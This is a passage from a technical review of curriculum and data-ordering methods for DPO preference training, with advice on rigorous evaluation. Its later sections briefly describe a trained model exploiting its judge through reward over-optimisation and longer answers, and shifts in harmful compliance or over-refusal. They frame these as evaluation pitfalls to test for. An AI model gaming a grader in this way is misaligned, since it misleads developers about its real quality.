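Refreshing the reference means replacing it with the current model, usually between stages. This resets every implicit reward to zero and every weight to 0.5. It also lets the model drift further from where it started. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, show that if each of N stages reaches its optimum, the final model satisfies

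$$\pi_N \propto \pi_0 \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big),$$

where π₀ is the starting model and $r_t$ is the reward that stage t teaches. If three stages all teach the same reward, the result is what a single run would aim for with β divided by three. A staged run might beat an ordinary one for that reason alone, so a fair comparison should include an ordinary run with a smaller β.

The learning rate matters too, because many training runs raise it during a brief warm-up and then lower it along a cosine curve to almost zero. If the warm-up takes 10% of the steps, the first third of training gets 54% of the total learning rate, the middle third gets 39%, and the last third gets 7%. The last ninth gets only 0.3%. Shuffling would give the hard pairs a proportional share, but training on them last under this schedule nearly discards them. Unless the rate is constant or restarts at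 every stage, comparing sorted with shuffled data therefore tests the effect of selection as well as order.

### Early curricula for preference data

Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, made preference pairs without asking anyone to judge them. They collected responses to 52,000 prompts from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, and always marked the stronger model's response as chosen. Training began with pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT responses. These are the easier pairs, since GPT-4 beats InstructGPT 95.3% of the time on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, while ChatGPT beats it 89.4% of the time. Over one pass through the data, the share of ChatGPT and InstructGPT pairs rose linearly from zero to 100%. Xu and colleagues report that this order led to considerable improvements.

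Their results for training on only one kind of pair suggest another interpretation. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after one pass of DPO. The last column gives its win rate against the same base model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses.

| Chosen and rejected response | How often the stronger model wins | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |
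| ChatGPT and InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT are the most closely matched models on the leaderboard, yet training on their pairs produced a better model than training on pairs from ChatGPT and InstructGPT. This is probably because GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the size of the gap. The curriculum changes the quality of the chosen responses as well as the gap, because they come from GPT-4 at the start and from ChatGPT at the end. A cleaner test would use GPT-4 for the chosen responses throughout and change only the model that writes the rejected ones.

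*Curry-DPO* (Pattnaik et al., 2024) makes several pairs from the ranked responses to each prompt and trains on the most clearly separated pairs first. *sDPO* (Kim et al., 2024) splits the preference data into portions and uses the model trained on each portion as the reference model for the next. Both teams reported better models than standard DPO. A staged method like sDPO can change the reference model without relying on difficulty, so experiments on training order need to control for the reference model separately.

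### Sorting by prompt and by gap

In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue that a score gap captures only part of a pair's difficulty, because the prompt can be difficult too. To measure a prompt's complexity, they sample ten responses and calculate each one's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a separate language model predicts the text. They treat a prompt as more complex when the ten values vary more. On 500 prompts, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity. Their second measure is the reward gap, the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two responses in a pair. The two measures are almost unrelated on UltraFeedback, with a correlation of 0.12.

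Dividing each measure into thirds gives a 3 by 3 grid with roughly 7,000 pairs in each cell. Li, Geng and colleagues tried four fixed routes through the grid. The best route on UltraFeedback runs diagonally, from simple prompts with large gaps to complex prompts with small gaps.

| | Large gap | Medium gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 1st | 3rd | 6th |
| Medium prompt | 2nd | 5th | 8th |
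| Complex prompt | 4th | 7th | 9th |

In a self-paced version, the training program computed the loss on held-out pairs from every unused cell after each stage, then moved to the cell where the loss had fallen most. The resulting route was close to the diagonal one, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

Every curriculum run mixed in pairs from the previous stage and updated the reference model whenever the trained model had drifted more than a set distance from it. One control used the same procedure but assigned pairs to the nine stages at random. The table gives averages over five seeds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

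| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.52 | 28.4% | 22.1% |
| Standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Sorted by prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Sorted by gap only | 8.28 | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Best fixed route through the grid | 8.48 | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Self-paced route | 8.52 | 41.8% | 35.6% |

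The standard deviations on MT-Bench are 0.04 to 0.06, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the larger differences. The pattern was the same for a Qwen model trained on OpenAssistant, a human-ranked dataset, where standard DPO scored 7.68, random stages 7.60, the gap-only order 7.82 and the self-paced route 8.05. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best route beat the gap-only order by 2.4 points on Arena-Hard (the paper reports this as an absolute improvement of 4.7%, but 4.7% is the relative improvement).

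GPT-4 models both scored the gaps and judged some of the tests, which could favour the curricula. Two checks reduce this concern. Replacing GPT-4's scores with those of an open reward model lowered the best fixed route's MT-Bench score by only 0.03. In a blind comparison of responses to 300 prompts, three annotators preferred the curriculum's responses to standard DPO's in 58% of comparisons and standard DPO's in 27%. Against the gap-only order, the figures were 52% and 32%.

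### How much of the gain comes from order

The random-stage control differs from standard DPO in staging, mixing and refreshing, which together lower its MT-Bench score by 0.07. Sorting the stages by gap adds 0.20, taking the diagonal route adds another 0.20, and self-pacing adds 0.04. By this arithmetic, order accounts for the whole 0.37-point gain over standard DPO and also offsets the 0.07-point loss from the other changes.

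The arithmetic assumes that refreshing has the same effect in every staged run, which may not be true. Refreshes depend on how far the model has drifted, so a sorted run may refresh at different times from a random one. Li, Geng and colleagues report no sorted run with a fixed reference. On their best fixed route, which used sorted data, doubling the drift threshold lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.48 to 8.35, and removing the mixed-in pairs instead lowered it to 8.38. They picked the best settings using the same tests they report, which probably inflates the result slightly.

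The result also depends on the baseline. A second baseline in the study, which trains on all pairs in random order, scores only 7.98, but Li, Geng and colleagues don't explain clearly how it differs from standard DPO. If it is the right comparison for staged runs that use the whole dataset, staging and refreshing raised the score by 0.10 instead of lowering it by 0.07.

The learning rate follows the warm-up and cosine schedule described earlier. If one schedule covers the whole run, the cell with complex prompts and small gaps gets about 0.3% of the total learning rate, ignoring the effect of mixing. The random-stage control can't detect this because its last stage is an ordinary sample of the data. The benefit may come from giving less weight to unreliable labels. The results by measure partly fit this explanation, since putting small gaps last helps, while putting complex prompts last does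 almost nothing by itself.

Other results in the study count against this explanation. A baseline that weights pairs by their reward gap without sorting them scores 8.20, lower than the gap-only order. The curriculum's largest gain over standard DPO in any reported MT-Bench category was in mathematics, where the score rose from 6.95 to 7.68. Gao and colleagues found that dropping high-loss pairs lowered mathematics scores, so a curriculum that merely discarded the hard pairs might have lowered them too. Order probably contributes something in this study, and training on only the first six cells, in shuffled order, would have given a better idea of how much.

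Li, Geng and colleagues also claim that the curriculum filters out noise. When they reversed 20% of the labels, standard DPO lost 0.47 points on MT-Bench and the curriculum lost 0.30. But a pair's place in the grid depends on its prompt and the size of its gap, and reversing its label changes neither. Random reversals would be about as common in the first stage as in the last, so the order can't have filtered out the wrong labels. The curriculum may be more robust for another reason, such as the refreshed reference model.

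### The theory behind the grid

Li, Geng and colleagues justify using two measures with an analysis of gradient variance, which is how much the updates from individual pairs differ. The DPO gradient is a direction multiplied by a weight. They argue that complex prompts make the direction vary more and small gaps make the weight vary more, so a curriculum should control both. They trained a standard DPO model and measured the variance in each cell, shown here multiplied by 10,000.

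| | Low distinguishability | Medium | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Medium prompt | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| Complex prompt | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

In the paper, distinguishability means the gap between the two scores, so high distinguishability should mean a clear winner. The theory predicts the most variance when distinguishability is low, but in the table the variance roughly doubles as distinguishability rises. Elsewhere, the paper numbers the cells from easiest to hardest, so a large gap gets a low number. The table fits the theory if its column headings refer to those numbers, but contradicts it if they refer to distinguishability itself.

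The theory has a weakness under either reading. Li, Geng and colleagues write that small gaps keep the implicit reward difference near zero, which makes the weight swing between values near 0 and 1. But a difference near zero gives a weight near 0.5. Differences of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 give weights of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, whereas differences of 0, 2 and 4 give 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02. The weight changes fastest around zero, so the argument would work if the differences were equally spread out in every cell. However, a model soon learns some large-gap pairs much better than others, which would spread their differences more widely. The table may therefore be correct as printed.

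None of this affects the benchmark scores, but it means the curriculum might have succeeded while starting with the noisiest gradients. If so, lower variance can't explain why it worked.

### Order and reference model tested separately

Li, Yan and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the grid study, though on a different kind of model. They trained LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, to stop describing things that aren't there. Each of their 21,000 training examples has two images that differ in some important detail and a response that matches each image. The difficulty score adds the model's uncertainty, the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings, and a measure of how much the images differ in fine structure. Similar images therefore count as more difficult, as similar responses do in a hard pair, but image similarity is only one of the score's three parts.

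They sorted the examples into three stages and tested sorting and refreshing separately and together. The counts below are converted from their percentages, and lower is better.

| Training | Descriptions with invented objects, out of 300 | Hallucinated answers, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sorted nor refreshed | 27 | 40 |
| Refreshed only | 27 | 38 |
| Sorted only | 29 | 36 |
| Sorted and refreshed | 21 | 31 |

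Sorting without refreshing gave mixed results, with two more bad descriptions and four fewer bad answers. Only sorting and refreshing together gave a clear improvement. We would expect this from the DPO weights if the later stages contained many label errors, because refreshing stops those errors from getting extra weight. The table is weak evidence, though, because it appears to show only one run of each kind. The full method beats the plain one by six in one column and nine in the other, while the chance variation in a difference between two rows is about seven answers in each column.

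Li, Yan and colleagues also ran the stages in reverse, from most to least difficult. The number of bad descriptions rose from 30 after the first stage to 34 after the second and 37 after the third. The final model produced 16 more bad descriptions than the model trained in the usual order, and 14 more hallucinated answers (45 compared with 31). Both differences are about twice the chance variation, so this is better evidence that order matters. The reversed model was no better than the untrained one, which produced 36 bad descriptions and 41 hallucinated answers.

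However, the stages differ in source as well as difficulty. Most of the least difficult examples come from a single dataset of human corrections, while the harder stages draw heavily on other sources, so reversing the stages also changed which dataset the model saw last. The least difficult stage isn't harmful in itself, since it cut bad descriptions from 36 to 25 when it came first. But the effect of reversing the stages may depend on how these datasets interact, and it is weak evidence about the order of pairs within one dataset.

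### Small-gap pairs at the end

MixDPO, a method from Pang and colleagues, sorts UltraFeedback pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest and trains with DPO until the gap falls below 0.5 on a 10-point scale. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data.

Many of these last pairs are ties. In one, the prompt is "Hello! How have you been?" One response explains that an AI has no feelings, the other says that it is doing well, and both are rated 7, but the dataset still records one as chosen. DPO would train the model to prefer this arbitrary choice, whereas fine-tuning on it would only teach the model to produce a decent response, and either response would work equally well for that.

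Pang and colleagues motivated the order by training separate models on 5,000 pairs with large, medium and small gaps. Larger gaps gave better models, but this is evidence about which pairs to select, not how to order them. They also compared sorted with shuffled data directly and report that sorting improved DPO. In their main ablation, they started from the same sorted DPO training and then either continued DPO on the small-gap pairs, stopped early, or switched to fine-tuning. They report that switching gave the best length-adjusted win rate.

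That ablation tests only how to use the last 12% of pairs, so it doesn't show whether the order of the other 88% matters. It doesn't include a run with DPO on shuffled pairs and then fine-tuning on the small-gap pairs. If such a run did equally well, the benefit would come from choosing the right loss for each pair, and the developer wouldn't need to sort the rest. The learning rate is again a problem because, if one cosine schedule covers the whole sorted DPO run, the small-gap pairs get about 0.3% of the learning rate summed over all steps, compared with 12% in a shuffled run. Sorting would then help largely because the model barely trains on those pairs.

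These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Standard DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, last two tenths swapped | 8.7% | 30.3% |
| MixDPO, switching at a gap of 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
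| MixDPO, switching at a gap of 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The swapped run applies DPO to the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps and fine-tuning to the tenth before it. Its adjusted win rate falls below that of standard DPO, even though four-fifths of the training is unchanged, which suggests that the gain depends on keeping the ties out of DPO training. Pang and colleagues present the run as a test of robustness to noisy ratings, since the result is still comparable with the baselines.

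The gain also depends on the threshold for the switch. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the adjusted win rate by more than half, and at 1.5 the model barely improved on its starting point. Fine-tuning on all the chosen responses did even worse, with an adjusted win rate of 0.3%. A developer would therefore have to find a suitable threshold for each dataset by trial and error.

The improvement also does not hold on every test. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model's win rate was 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with standard DPO, although Pang and colleagues write that their method consistently beats the baselines. MixDPO's raw win rate is 22 points above its adjusted one, compared with 7 points for standard DPO. Such a large difference usually means that a model's responses are long, although Pang and colleagues credit the fine-tuning stage with preventing overlong responses. The DPO baseline is another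 team's released model, so differences in training settings may also account for part of the gap between the two methods.

### Sorting by embedding distance

The same study comes closest to testing a curriculum from easy to hard pairs. In an appendix, Pang and colleagues reran MixDPO using the distance between the two responses' BGE-large embeddings instead of the rating gap. Sorting by distance gave an adjusted win rate of 8.8%, slightly below standard DPO's 9.4%, and a raw win rate of 19.1%, slightly above standard DPO's 16.8%. Sorting by rating gap gave 14.4% and 36.7%.

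This run isn't a fair test of a curriculum based on distance. It used one-tenth the learning rate of the rating-gap run, and it used fine-tuning instead of DPO on the last pairs. There was also no shuffled run with the same settings to compare it with. The curriculum could be better than this result suggests, but its small lead in raw win rate could also come from the fine-tuning.

In the appendix, Pang and colleagues also compare rating gaps with embedding distances across UltraFeedback. They found a negative correlation, with larger rating gaps tending to go with closer embeddings. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the embedding model, BGE-large, may be the cause. Blair and colleagues found that encoders including BGE-large placed an opinion closer to its reversal than to a reworded version of it more than 90% of the time.

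Two of their example pairs show how this can happen. In the first, the prompt asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. One response correctly says that animals have none, and the other says that hyenas have around 100. The responses share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but their GPT-4-style ratings are 10 and 2. The replies to "Hello! How have you been?" in the second pair have less in common but the same rating. A curriculum ordered from low to high similarity could well put the greeting pair first and the hyena pair last.

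The direction of the correlation needs checking before anyone relies on it. In the same passage, Pang and colleagues report that the rating gap correlates positively with validation loss, which would make large-gap pairs the hardest to learn. That contradicts the premise of their method, so they may have reversed one of the scales, and they could have done the same with embedding distance. But even a correlation near zero would be a problem for applying the results for gap-based curricula to embeddings. The usual argument for starting with easy pairs assumes that they have clearer winners, and there is no sign of that in this dataset.

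### Whether order adds to selection

The clearest null result comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that training on low-loss pairs worked about as well when the pairs were shuffled as when they were sorted. A curriculum that covered their whole dataset would have produced a worse model than one that stopped before the high-loss pairs.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), an older study of image classifiers, found much the same. It compared thousands of easy-first, hard-first and random orderings. On standard benchmarks, random orderings did as well as the others or better, but starting with easy examples helped when training time was short or the labels were noisy. Both conditions are common in preference training, where many runs make only one pass over the data and annotators often disagree about the labels. The study therefore suggests little benefit from a curriculum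 on clean data with plenty of training, but it doesn't rule out a benefit in preference training.

Sorting by reward gap probably helps somewhat, at least when the developer also refreshes the reference model. The grid study used five seeds, a random-stage control and human judges, which is more than most work in this area. It is unknown how much of its gain would remain with a constant learning rate, or when compared with simply dropping the small-gap pairs. The only evidence on sorting by embedding similarity is one confounded run, which showed no clear benefit. For a developer who has only similarity scores, shuffling is the better default unless her own tests favour an order.

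A developer should be especially careful about training on hard pairs last if she kept them for a reason. Suppose she paid pharmacists to label pairs of near-identical answers that differ in the dose. If these pairs make up a ninth of the data and she trains on them last with a cosine schedule, they get about 0.3% of the total learning rate, and most of the money she spent on labeling is wasted.

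## Testing whether a selection or an order worked

Suppose a model trained on easy pairs has a win rate of 75% and one trained on random pairs has 70%. The 5-point gain might come from better pairs, different prompts, a different number of updates, longer answers or luck. To find out which, the developer needs comparisons that change one thing at a time, and enough test prompts and training runs to distinguish a gain of that size from noise.

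### Comparisons that isolate a cause

| Compare the new method with | What this rules out if the gain remains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random subset of equal size | The gain came from training on less data | Whether pairs or prompts made the difference |
| All the data | The discarded pairs would have helped more | Whether a random subset would have done as well |
| Different pairs from the same prompts | The selected prompts were better | Which property of the pairs mattered |
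| The same pairs, shuffled | The gain came from selection | Whether order or staging helped |
| The same number of stages, filled at random | Staging or refreshing the reference model produced the gain | Whether the direction mattered |
| The same stages in reverse order | Any sorted order would have worked | Whether the stages differ in something besides difficulty |

The size of the gain can depend on the baseline. Li, Geng and colleagues' curriculum scored 8.25 on MT-Bench with half of UltraFeedback. Standard DPO scored 8.15 with all the data, and the curriculum's 0.10-point lead suggests that it can reduce the data needed. With half the data, standard DPO scored 7.88, and the 0.37-point lead over that run is the fairer measure of what the curriculum itself adds. Their random-stage control rules out staging alone as the cause, but they report no run in reverse order.

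A run on all the data usually makes more updates than a run on a subset, so the developer can train two models on the subset, one for a single pass and one for as many updates as the full run. The win-rate tables in Zhang and colleagues don't include a model trained on all the pairs, so they don't show whether the discarded half of HH-RLHF would have helped.

To separate selection from order, a developer needs four runs. These win rates are invented.

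| | Shuffled | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60% | 63% |
| Selected pairs | 66% | 66% |

Selection adds 6 points when the data is shuffled. Sorting adds 3 points when all the pairs are used but nothing after selection. Sorting may have helped only by placing the harmful pairs late in training, when the learning rate was low, and selection removes those pairs. Repeating all four runs with a constant learning rate would test that explanation. A developer who compared only the shuffled full set with the sorted selected set would see a 6-point gain and might wrongly credit the sorting.

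### Why a larger margin may not mean better responses

A model's margin can improve while its win rate falls, because the margin is measured on existing test pairs and the win rate on responses the model writes itself.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Implicit reward accuracy instead compares how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training changes these to −46 and −41. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.1, a margin of 0.5 in favour of the chosen response, but the model is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected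 one.

Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia 2.8B model on HH-RLHF with DPO, which mostly widened the margin on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. At the lowest validation loss, the trained model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly.

They also measured the win rate on 500 prompts from the training data. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from its reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling too, so it didn't reveal the drop in win rate.

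Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate. With IPO they found a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The models are old and much of the evidence comes from one summarisation dataset, but the results are relevant to Zhang and colleagues' work, which also used Pythia 2.8B and relied heavily on margins.

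In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) explain that training can improve the ranking of a fixed set of pairs while making worse responses outside it more likely, as in likelihood displacement. They recommend choosing checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, such as the win rate. The developer should use one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and another to measure the final result, and consider the same number of checkpoints for each method.

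The timing of the comparison matters as well. In the experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, models that could move far from the reference often reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch. If easy pairs move a model faster than random pairs, comparing the two only at the end could favour either one. It is better to plot the win rate against the distance from the reference model, estimated by averaging

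$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over responses that the trained model writes. If the easy model is ahead only because it has moved further, training the random model with a smaller β may close the gap.

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove harm. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as this probability fell, then worsened. The developer should record the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately and read newly generated responses to see what has become more likely.

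### Results by similarity band

An average over all test pairs can hide a gain limited to pairs like those in the training set. In this invented example, each band contains a third of the test pairs.

| Test pairs | Margin after random training | Margin after easy training |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar third | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Middle third | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Most similar third | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.23 |

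Training on easy pairs raises the average margin by 0.23, but the whole gain comes from easy test pairs, and the margin on hard test pairs falls. If the hard pairs include answers that differ only in a medical dose, that loss could matter more than the gain.

The developer should set the bands with one embedding model before training and use the same bands for every trained model. Win rates need a different method because they involve new responses. She can sample several answers to each test prompt from the reference model and group the prompts by the average similarity of those answers.

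Label errors make accuracy on the hard band harder to interpret. If 35% of its labels are reversed, even a model with perfect judgement would agree with only 65% of them. Asking several people to relabel that part of the test set would reduce this problem.

Li, Geng and colleagues report their results similarly, but divide the test data by prompt complexity and reward gap instead of similarity. Their curriculum beat standard DPO by 4.2 points in the easiest cell and 12.8 in the hardest, so the average gain didn't come only from easy examples.

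Splitting the test set also makes each estimate less precise. With three bands of equal size and similar variation in each, the standard error of the difference between two bands' gains is about 2.4 times that of the overall gain. Showing that a method helps one band more than another can therefore take about six times as many prompts as showing an overall gain of the same size.

### How many prompts a win rate needs

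Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a difference δ. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2},$$

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one prompt. If separate samples of prompts give win rates of 75% and 70%, the two variances add up:

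$$V = 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.3975.$$

With δ = 0.05, the developer needs about 1,250 prompts per model. With the 100 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, an independent comparison would have 80% power only if the difference were at least as large as 70% versus 86%.

Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. If the true difference is 5 points, an independent comparison on 100 prompts reaches significance only when the observed difference is at least about 12 points, more than twice the true one.

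Judging both models on the same prompts, against the same reference answers, usually reduces V. If q is the share of prompts on which exactly one model wins, then V = q − δ².

| Prompts on which the results differ | Correlation between results | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1,250 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 930 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 620 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 310 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of prompts needed. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that pairing roughly halves the variance on many benchmarks. Those benchmarks test tasks such as coding and mathematics, so a developer should run a pilot test to measure the correlation for her own win rates.

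For paired results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Suppose that, of 620 prompts, the easy model alone wins on 78 and the random model alone wins on 46. The test statistic is (78 − 46)/√124 = 2.9, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The judge could also compare the two models' answers directly. If its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model with the same strengths on every prompt, win rates of 75% and 70% against the reference would imply that the easy model wins 56% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference from 50% would take about 500 prompts.

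A developer can also sample several answers to each prompt and average their scores. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Judging one answer to each of 1,980 new questions would take the same number of judgements and reduce it to about 4.2 points, so adding new prompts is better if the developer can get them.

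These calculations treat prompts as independent. Paraphrases of one question, or several turns from one conversation, form a cluster and carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Testing several subsets also increases the chance of a false positive. At a 5% threshold, comparing easy, hard and centroid subsets with a random one gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by three corrects for this but requires about a third more prompts. When *evalci* (2026) applied a correction of this kind to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

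### Variation between training runs

More prompts give a better measurement of one trained model, but they don't show whether another run would give the same result. If the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between two methods, each averaged over m runs, is at least

$$s\sqrt{2/m}.$$

If the standard deviation between runs, s, is 2 points and each method is run once, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 2.8 points, so a 5-point gain would not be significant even with unlimited prompts. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. With so few runs, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* favours Welch's t-test, which allows for the extra uncertainty in estimating s.

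The developer should draw a new random subset for each run, because a single subset may be unusually good by chance. A new seed should also change the order of shuffled data. In the study by Li, Geng and colleagues, Arena-Hard scores for the 8-billion-parameter models varied by about 1 point between runs. Some models are far less stable, as Oh and colleagues found with Gemma-2B.

Averaging several checkpoints from one run can't replace separate runs. In Wang's example of two training runs on a coding benchmark, averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score of a paired comparison from 1.7 to 3.5. This is much stronger evidence that those two runs differed, but it doesn't show that the methods would differ again in new runs.

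A null test can reveal sources of error that the formulas miss. The developer trains two models on different random subsets and compares them as if one had used the new method. If such comparisons often produce 5-point differences, a 5-point gain from easy pairs is weak evidence that the selection helped. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test on two samples from the same model. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

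### Length and the choice of judge

Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. The risk is especially high when training on easy pairs, whose low cosine similarity may partly reflect a difference in length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that smaller models rely more heavily on length when learning from preferences.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduces a benchmark that tries to remove this advantage. The benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers (*RainbowPO*, 2024). It then calculates the length-controlled win rate as if both answers had the same length.

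For example, suppose a model wins 65% of comparisons, or log-odds of 0.62. If length accounts for 0.5 of that in the regression, 0.12 remains, and the adjusted win rate is 53%. *RainbowPO* reports that controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

The length adjustment works only if each model produces both long and short answers. If every answer is longer than the baseline's, the regression's estimate of how shorter ones would have done is a guess. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggest prompting models for shorter or longer answers where needed. A developer should report the average length along with both win rates. The adjustment may also remove a real benefit if users need the extra detail.

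Problems also arise when the same judge scores the training pairs and grades the trained model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a related problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second to imitate it. Optimising a language model too far against the second reward model could lower its score from the first. If the second had also graded the result, the language model would have seemed to keep improving.

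Using a different judge for the final test reduces this risk, but both judges may favour longer or more confident-sounding answers. The developer should therefore have people compare some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Repeating the selection with another scorer, as Li, Geng and colleagues did, also helps. This overlap doesn't arise if a rule uses only embeddings and people label the pairs, but the judge may still favour longer answers.

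### Refusals and harmful answers

A win rate on harmlessness prompts doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. If both models explain how to commit a crime, the judge may pick the less detailed answer as the winner. The developer also needs to count how often each model complies with a set of harmful requests. She should include a separate set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.

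She should report the two rates separately for every subset and compare them with the rates before preference training. Preference training can make refusals rarer, as *Unintentional Unalignment* showed, and general benchmarks may miss the change.

Measuring rare failures takes a large test set. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 requests with no failures.

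When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can also outnumber them. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 2% of safe answers. The measured rate will be 2.9%, and most of the flagged answers will be safe. The developer can estimate these errors and correct for them by checking samples of both flagged and unflagged answers by hand.

### Common failures and how to test for them

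| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses become less likely | The margin grows while both log-probabilities fall | Record the two separately and read new responses to see what became more likely |
| The model trains for too long | The margin keeps growing after the win rate peaks | Compare win rates at several checkpoints and at equal distance from the reference |
| Outputs get longer | The raw win rate rises much more than the length-controlled one | Report average length and compare answers of similar length |
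| Gains occur on easy test pairs only | The average improves but the most similar band doesn't | Report every band and relabel the hard test pairs |
| The subset has better prompts | The gain disappears when every subset uses the same prompts | Select different pairs from the same prompts |
| Sorting works by underweighting the last pairs | The gain disappears with a constant learning rate | Compare sorted, shuffled and reversed runs at a constant rate |
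| The result depends on a lucky run | The sign of the gain changes between seeds | Repeat each method and run a null test on random subsets |
| The model exploits the judge | Only the judge that scored the training data reports a gain | Use a different judge and blind human comparisons |
| Safety gets worse | The model complies with more harmful requests or refuses more harmless ones | Measure both rates before and after training |
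| Other skills get worse | The win rate rises while scores on mathematics or coding fall | Run benchmarks with known answers before and after training |
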